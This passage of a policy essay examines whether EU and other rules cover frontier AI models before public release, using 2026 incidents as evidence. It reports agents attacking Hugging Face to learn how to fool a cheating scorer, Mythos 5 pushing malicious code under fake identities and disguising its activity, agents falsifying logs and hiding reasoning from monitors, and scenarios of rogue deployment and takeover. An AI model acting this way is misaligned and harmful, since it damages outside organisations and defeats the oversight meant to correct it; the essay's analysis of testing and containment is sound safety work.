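Pistillo replies that this exclusion applies only until one of the Act's triggers occurs. If giving a system to employees puts it into service, the exclusion ends that day, whether or not a public launch follows. Recital 25 supports him because it preserves the duty to comply once a company puts the result of its research into service. Article 2(8) therefore can't settle whether the Act covers internal use. It exempts the training and testing that come before such use, though Pistillo thinks it unclear whether every stage, from planning to safety training, qualifies.

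The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's other provisions on such testing concern trial participants and trials of high-risk systems outside a supervised setting, which suggests that lawmakers had planned field tests in mind. It is much less clear whether the exception also covers a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the outside world.

Lawmakers could have clarified this when they amended the Act in July 2026 through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was mainly about simplifying compliance. They left both research exemptions in Article 2 unchanged.

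### What the Code of Practice requires, and when

Article 55 requires testing but doesn't give a timetable. The timetable comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary and can help developers show that they comply with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof.

The Code's first principle is that companies should assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life, including development before and after launch, but its individual duties cover that period less uniformly. The last column of the table below assumes that the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

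| Duty | When it falls due | If the model never launches |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before launch | Due four weeks after the notification |
| Lighter evaluations | At trigger points that the company sets, throughout the model's life | Due |
| Full risk assessment | Before launch, and again under the Code's conditions for updates | No launch date to force one, though a worrying light evaluation may lead to one |
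| Model report to the AI Office | Before launch | Not due |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months after launch, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework or its own compliance | Due only if the company has such doubts |
| Serious incident report | Within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; separate deadlines for other harms | Due |

The lighter evaluations are the Code's main departure from the discrete-release assumption. A company must decide in advance when it will run them and justify its choices in its framework. It can define the triggers by time, computing power used in training, stage of development, who has access or what the model is allowed to do. For example, it might run automated hacking tests each time the computing power used in a training run doubles, and again before employees get access. If the results are worrying, the company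 must test more widely or carry out the full assessment.

These evaluations may be fairly weak. They don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing, and the company chooses the trigger points. A company that chose only a few, late in development, could comply while learning little about its model during the months when engineers were already using it. Pistillo points to a firmer rule elsewhere in the Code, which allows a company to continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That rule applies well before launch, but the company again makes the judgment itself.

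The model report is much more closely tied to release. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. Pistillo adds that it must cover how the company has used the model so far, including to develop other models, and how the versions on sale or in use differ in their risks and protections. This comparison of versions directly checks the same-version premise. But a regulator who first learns of a year of internal use just before launch can't do much about it. Kwon and Casper note that the main document for internal systems is the framework, which describes a company's procedures at a high level.

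According to the think tank CSET, companies must do the full risk assessment at major deployment decisions, such as a new release or a significant update, so the Code does require some re-testing. Kwon and Casper find that a material change in capabilities calls for a new assessment, but that the provider decides what is material. A developer that retrains an internal model every day could be tempted, as under California's law, to judge each change too small to count. The Code also lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. That is reasonable for a model that has barely changed, but it makes the judgment about what has changed more important.

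The yearly review of the framework has a less obvious gap, because the 12 months don't start until the company places the model on the market. The other ground for a review, which does not require a launch, includes serious incidents and near misses that suggest unacceptable risk, even if they involve similar models, and signs that safeguards are becoming less effective. A careful company might therefore review its framework after another developer's accident, though a less careful one could decide that the accident had no bearing on its own models.

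Incident reporting depends least on a launch. Kwon and Casper conclude that it applies across the model's life. The AI Act Explorer's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies must keep the reports up to date and retain them for at least five years. The Code also requires companies to record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident. Such reporting doesn't prevent the first accident, but a regulator can learn from it that the before-release premise has failed.

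The Code also addresses the ceiling premise. Companies assessing a model should consider the software that others may foreseeably connect it to and the computing power available when it runs. This guards against testing a model only in a plain chat window, but it doesn't cover tools that nobody foresees.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of these rules began before the Commission could enforce them. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

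In late August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information from the Commission. The requests were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act, and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

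In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

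Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubted in October that the AI Act applied to the two incidents, because both happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The sceptics have a better argument in Article 2(8), which explicitly mentions testing, than in Article 2(6), which would be a poor defence for any model that its developer built to sell. How far Article 2(8) protects the companies depends largely on the model's status at the time of the test. If the model was already on sale in the Union, the exclusion no longer applied. If it was unreleased but European employees were already using it for ordinary work, the exclusion would not apply on Pistillo's reading either. If neither was true, the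 Commission would probably have to argue that a test which reaches other organisations' live systems takes place in real-world conditions, whatever the company intended.

The Commission also has an argument that depends less on the status of the test. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, so a company that later sells the model may have to show that it assessed those risks properly. This argument is plausible, but it may conflict with an exclusion for development activity. One way to reconcile them is to treat the breach as selling the model without having dealt with what the test revealed, rather than running the test. If the company signed the Code, the Commission could more simply ask whether it reviewed its framework after the incident.

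The Commission can still obtain a lot of information while the scope is in dispute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, with access to source code if necessary. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined solely for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, even if it is based in the United States. None of the American rules currently gives officials comparable access to a model. But the Commission still has to know what to ask, and in this case it knew partly because the companies had disclosed the incidents.

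Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or delay until January. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations, and that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

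## Checking for risk from internal use before release

Whether a law covers a model that never leaves its developer matters only if such a model can do serious harm. To check the before-release premise, an assessor needs to know how long a company's staff use a model before anyone else does, what they let it do, and what has gone wrong during that time.

### Measuring the gap

The internal-to-public gap is the time between the day employees start using a model for real work and the day it launches. Both dates can be defined in more than one way. A company may give an early checkpoint to a few testers and open it to all its engineers weeks later. A launch can mean access for chosen partners or for any paying customer. An assessor should record all of these dates, because the gap can look short or long depending on which ones a company picks.

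Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, has the clearest dates for the gap between internal use and external release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records that an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a small group had tested it. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and gave access to a limited set of partners who maintain important software, but it decided against a general release.

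Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used and safety-tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023. They think the gap between internal use and release has shortened since then, and cite three weeks for GPT-5. But that is how long METR had the model before launch, and they acknowledge in a note that OpenAI may have been testing it for longer. The developer always has the model first, so an outside tester's access gives only a minimum for the gap, and the evidence that gaps are shrinking is weak.

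Internal use sometimes has no clear start date. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff therefore presumably used successive checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model, while it was still being trained.

OpenAI's staff also used GPT-6 Astra for at least 24 days before its system card came out. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had paused some of its work on the model but would eventually release it, and the system card was published on 3 September. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post in which he added that the gain in productivity had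 brought some plans forward by about six months.

Other models do important work with no release planned. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes an internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Safe Superintelligence has planned from the start to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so everything it makes before then would probably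 stay inside the company.

A count of days also leaves out how much work the model does. A model that ten people try for six months may be less of a concern than one that runs thousands of unsupervised jobs in a week. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions that would give outsiders a better measure:

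- Which tasks do internal models perform, and how many employees can use them?
- How long do the models usually run without a human steering them: seconds, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the code that trains frontier models does a human expert review?
- What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to models that do this sensitive work?
- How far do internal models exceed public ones in fields such as hacking?

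Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They accept that some answers would help competitors, so they suggest publishing summaries and sharing the details only with regulators and auditors.

They also count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as generating training data, even when the public can use the same model. This is useful because the gap alone can miss risks from internal use. Suppose a company releases a model the day it finishes training and, that same day, gives its own copy permission to start training runs. The gap is zero, but testing the public version at launch would provide little evidence of what the internal copy could do with that permission.

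### How internal use differs from public use

Models used inside a company often refuse fewer requests than the public versions. Kwon and Casper note that companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and development. These versions have legitimate uses. For example, Anthropic used one of Mythos Preview in a virology trial because refusals would have made the model's knowledge hard to measure. Even the ordinary internal version may perform tasks that are unavailable to customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 explains that the public model, Fable 5, has filters that detect requests for help building frontier AI and either block them or pass them to an older model. Anthropic added the filters to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but its own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before release, including for AI research.

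Internal and public AI systems differ more in their permissions than in what they refuse to do. A public chatbot can't change the code on its developer's servers, but an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, write new code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) distinguish between permission to read, to write and to execute, and the danger grows with each. A model that can read the company's safety code can learn how the company would catch it. If it can also write code, it can propose a change that weakens the safety checks, which a human reviewer may still reject. If it can execute the change, the review may come too late. Stix and colleagues expect the speed at which AI writes code to put pressure on companies to skip that review.

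Employees may also be able to edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any request. Stix and colleagues mention that xAI's Grok 3 reportedly had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could spot the odd behaviour because Grok was a public product, but nobody outside the company would notice a similar instruction in an internal model.

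This lack of outside scrutiny weakens the incentive to be careful. A company that sells an unreliable product loses customers and reputation, but it can fix or ignore an internal failure privately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployments than about how they handle external ones. Stix and colleagues conceded in April 2025 that no public evidence showed what permissions internal systems had, so much of their account was informed guesswork. A year later, Anthropic published a much more concrete account.

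### What a day of testing missed

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of a large jump in ability and worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, it held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour check. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The assessments included replaying a week of real requests from the company's coding work and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do even under pressure. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders let the internal deployment go ahead.

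The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterward. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. While preparing code for an employee, it posted internal technical material on a public website. In rare cases it broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

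Its review identified several reasons why the check missed this. Rare behaviour shows up only across many sessions, and testers find it hard to simulate the long sessions in which the worst incidents occurred. A company that limits a model to a few testers also limits the variety of work they give it. More testing time would help with the first two problems, but the third is harder to fix because restricting access makes the check both safer and less informative.

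These incidents are mixed evidence about the before-release premise. The harm was modest, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic still considered the risk manageable. But it learned this only after giving the model access, and at least one mistake reached the public internet weeks before the launch. Unreleased models have done worse during evaluations, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

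OpenAI similarly checks models against its employees' work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious warnings as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This suggests a lower rate of misbehaviour, but the number of incidents also depends on how much the model is used. A company that halves the rate while giving its agents three times as much work will have more incidents than before.

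### Apollo's two scenarios

The known incidents in everyday internal use have been fairly small. Stix and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describe two ways internal use could lead to a catastrophe: loss of control through automated AI research and an undetected concentration of power.

Loss of control starts with a company using its best model to help develop the next one. The new model is better at research, so it takes over more of the work and produces a still better successor. Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. By one estimate, it improves threefold each year. If AI models doing research raised this to ninefold, a normal year's progress would take half a year, because two threefold improvements in a row make a ninefold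 one.

Improving efficiency 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold doubles the speed of progress, because two years of 3-fold gains multiply to 9. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling, but that would require a 27-fold improvement a year, with a normal year's progress taking four months. The numbers are hypothetical. The safety concern is that staff would have less time to examine each model before the next one replaced it, and the public would have less time to prepare.

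The loop becomes much more dangerous if one of the models is scheming, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In Apollo's example, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more independence. It then encounters ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. Training rewards the results it gets by working around these obstacles, so over many rounds it learns to gather resources and avoid oversight. By the time anyone notices, it may be running much of the company's research and shaping its own successors, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

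The other scenario could happen without a scheming model. If AI systems could make rapid progress through better software alone, a company could pull far ahead without building the data centres that outsiders would normally notice. A few executives or researchers with privileged access could then use those systems to dominate markets or even seize political power. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or expose the plan, whereas an AI workforce might do neither. Stix and colleagues also describe an unintended version, in which a government gradually comes to depend on one company's AI for critical decisions.

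Both scenarios assume that AI can take over most of the work of AI research, and that progress doesn't stall for lack of chips. The first had not come true by June 2026, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. Loss of control also requires monitoring to fail for a long time, and secret concentration of power requires companies to keep quiet. So far companies have been eager to announce what their internal models achieve, which makes complete secrecy less likely. This is weak reassurance, though, because they choose what to announce.

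### METR's look inside four companies

METR has tested part of the loss-of-control argument on real internal models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies had decided which of their private information it could include.

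METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a deployment could withstand attempts to find it and shut it down. To answer these questions, it examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. When results were easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. One benchmark required agents to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth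 and anticipating what an adversary would do, and a lasting rogue deployment would need all three.

The evidence on motive came mostly from actual misbehaviour, including incidents that companies had reported to METR privately and cheating on METR's own tests. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. These findings match Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview and suggest that a rogue deployment might begin with something mundane, such as an agent trying to get more computing power to finish its assignment.

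On opportunity, METR found that the best models still had to reason in words to solve hard problems, so the companies could monitor that reasoning. Their monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it could be defeated.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

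This is the best outside evidence about internal models from that period, and METR disclosed its weaknesses. Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the release of its private information, so the public can't know whether others took part and withdrew. Companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its argument, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the joint report as a whole, whereas some did have that right over METR's earlier evaluations.

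The conclusion also covers only agents that run without permission, not employees who misuse a model or indirect harms, such as faster AI development leaving society less time to prepare. It may already be out of date. Sources told Mills in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. If this is common, METR's main reason for confidence in monitoring has weakened.

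### What a small circle of users makes safer

Supporters of launch testing can reasonably reply that a company has far fewer employees than customers. It also knows who its employees are, controls their computers and can withdraw their access. Kwon and Casper accept that this control partly explains why companies can tolerate weaker safeguards internally. Most people who want to use AI for fraud or cyberattacks don't work at a frontier developer, so mass misuse still begins at launch.

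The case of Mythos Preview supports this reply. Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it withheld general access because attackers might use the model too. Release can also increase the risk from a model's own misbehaviour. When Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, it had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments, neither of which had been a concern with Mythos Preview.

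The reply only partly addresses theft and insider misuse. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model would be no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder. But the model can still be stolen before the launch test. A company can vet its employees and log what they do, but a malicious insider may have a more capable model that refuses less. How serious this is depends on the company's controls on its staff, which tests of the public product don't measure.

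The reply is much weaker against harm that the model causes by itself. The researcher whose request led Mythos Preview to shut down everyone's jobs was a known employee with a legitimate task. The number of human users is also misleading when each may be directing several agents. Withdrawing access helps only if someone notices the problem and the harm stops when people stop using the model. If a model had corrupted its successor's training data, the successor could inherit the flaw even after the company had switched the first model off.

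Withdrawing access also disrupts a company that has come to rely on the model. OpenAI accepted some disruption when it paused some training and tightened security around Astra, as Fortune (2026) reported. But a team that has just moved its plans forward by six months has a reason to keep using the model.

The reply fails completely against concentration of power, because a small circle of privileged users is what makes that scenario possible. Not all developers rely on the reply. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

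Testing only at launch can therefore be adequate for mass misuse, but the other risks need an earlier trigger for testing. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, arguing why the model is safe to deploy. For Mythos Preview, that would have moved the report's deadline from April to February. But a February report would have relied on the 24-hour check, so Anthropic would have needed to revise it as it learned of the incidents.

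## When the safety test itself causes harm

Testers, like employees, use a model before its launch. This mattered little when a safety test meant asking a model written questions, since an alarming answer stayed on the tester's screen. But testing an agent means letting it act. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers give it a command line, hacking tools and a target, and leave it running for hours or days. Some connect it to the internet, because a real attacker would have a connection. Testers also usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

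Such an evaluation is a use of the model, often under looser conditions than any customer will get. If the agent goes beyond its task, it can do harm before anyone has decided whether to release the model. This happened in two tests in July 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular software flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. Most of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

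Warning signs had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training left notes for one another in a shared internal service and some reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to its technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the communication between agents was.

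A new message board appeared the next day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, all of which OpenAI had meant to isolate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

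Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents that had attacked its research systems. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right flags without using the intended flaw, but they believed the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating.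 They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part.

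OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training, where agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and had done so more often as training went on. It also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving a model the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut its tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level.

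OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and could redact non-public information. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of OpenAI's response. METR had far too much material for three people to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught some errors in these agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception. The finding about motive is still credible, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw written reasoning of the agents in the attack. Readers can check less of this evidence, because OpenAI let METR quote only thirty snippets of the reasoning directly.

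### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The second case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models tried to find protected data on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

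In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody's vigilance.

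These agents did not have to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. It had not told them to avoid contacting real people, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. The behaviour started on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the evaluation live. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

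Difficult tasks contributed, as they did at OpenAI. A faulty prompt led some agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits. But this doesn't fully explain what happened, since Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

In August, AISI could not say whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation for AISI and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as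 evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The problem may be shrinking if the reason is improved training, but if newer models are just better at noticing a test, their good behaviour in a replay is little evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

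### Is release still the important barrier?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", in a post on X quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He argued that a smart misaligned model will already do damage in training or in internal evaluations.

One could reply that these cases only show poor containment. AISI left internet access open. OpenAI continued despite warnings in May and June. Anthropic found four incidents, all in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment. Better engineering might have prevented all of these incidents, and launch would then still be when a model first interacts with the outside world.

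This reply explains why the before-release premise failed, but the premise is still wrong, because a break-in at another company's production systems is serious harm. The AISI case is weaker evidence because it was a near miss. A release gate also doesn't check containment during testing, so a regime that relies on the gate would not have found the weakness. OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released, so a launch-based rule would never have required a test of it.

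The reply also becomes weaker as models improve. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but don't solve the basic problem of building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. OpenAI saw this on a small scale after its July repairs fixed the weaknesses it knew about. Within days, its agents had found a previously unknown one.

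Still, Hobbhahn claims more than the evidence supports. He is reasoning about misaligned models, and the launch remains an important barrier to misuse by outsiders. The incidents also happened under unusual conditions, with filters off, tasks that were impossible or seemed so, and, in OpenAI's case, very long runs. AISI reported no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, so these cases don't show how often it would occur in ordinary internal use.

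The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that release is no longer the first barrier that matters for harm a model causes by itself. AISI seems to hold a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise argues that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control.

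California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The alert of 27 June seems to help the state's case, because staff knew then that agents in the same evaluation were behaving in ways nobody had intended. OpenAI could answer that it fixed what it found before restarting. California's claims were still allegations in early December.

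### What a test plan needs before it starts

Before testers measure what a model can do, they need a rough estimate that is good enough to choose the containment. They can start from the results of earlier checkpoints, run a few agents in a sealed environment, and widen the test if nothing goes wrong. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. The estimate should also cover groups of agents. METR found that the agents on OpenAI's message board reached milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Impossible tasks contributed to both incidents, so someone should also check beforehand that each task has a permitted solution, as AISI has started to do.

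The next step is to limit what agents can access. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends restricting agents' permissions and giving them short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. OpenAI is putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work, so that one failure doesn't open a path to the outside. A plan should also cap the number of agents and how long they run.

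An agent tested without internet access may fail at something a real attacker could get it to do, so making a test safer can weaken the ceiling premise. AISI is trying to keep some realism by building finer network controls into its simulated networks. Testers who have to cut off access completely should report that their result may be too low.

Someone also has to watch the test as it runs. AISI found its incident through general security monitoring, after the agent had been active for days. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Monitors should not depend on one kind of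 record, because METR found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had falsified parts of their own activity logs, in what appeared to be small experiments.

An alert is of little use unless someone has the authority to stop the test. On 27 June OpenAI's responders found the right evaluation but let it continue. Under the company's new rule, the teams on call are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The plan should name the people who can make that decision, preferably including someone who doesn't need the results, and those people should rehearse the shutdown. Stopping tens of thousands of agents may be difficult, and OpenAI is still developing company-wide tools for it.

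Finally, the plan should require testers to notify any outsiders the test affects. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. Hugging Face had to discover and stop the intruder itself, and didn't learn who it was until a week later. A promise to notify would not have helped Hugging Face sooner, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Testers therefore need a record of every outside system an agent reaches, kept where the agent can't alter it, and a notification deadline that starts when they first suspect contact. METR also wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

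## Checking that the version tested is the version in use

Even a well-contained test protects the public only if people then use the version that passed it. This assumption, the same-version premise, is hard to check because a product name such as ChatGPT or Grok covers many parts, and a company can change most of them without changing the name.

### What can differ

An assessor can start by listing the parts of the tested system and asking whether each one matches what customers get. The usual differences are these:

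- The weights come from a later checkpoint, because the developer kept training after it gave testers a copy.
- The developer has updated the model since launch without renaming it.
- The system prompt has changed.
- A router, which is software that decides which model answers each request, sends some of the traffic elsewhere, as the filters on Fable 5 do.
- The company serving the model has compressed it. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.
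- The filters are stricter or looser than they were during the test.

Default settings matter too, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

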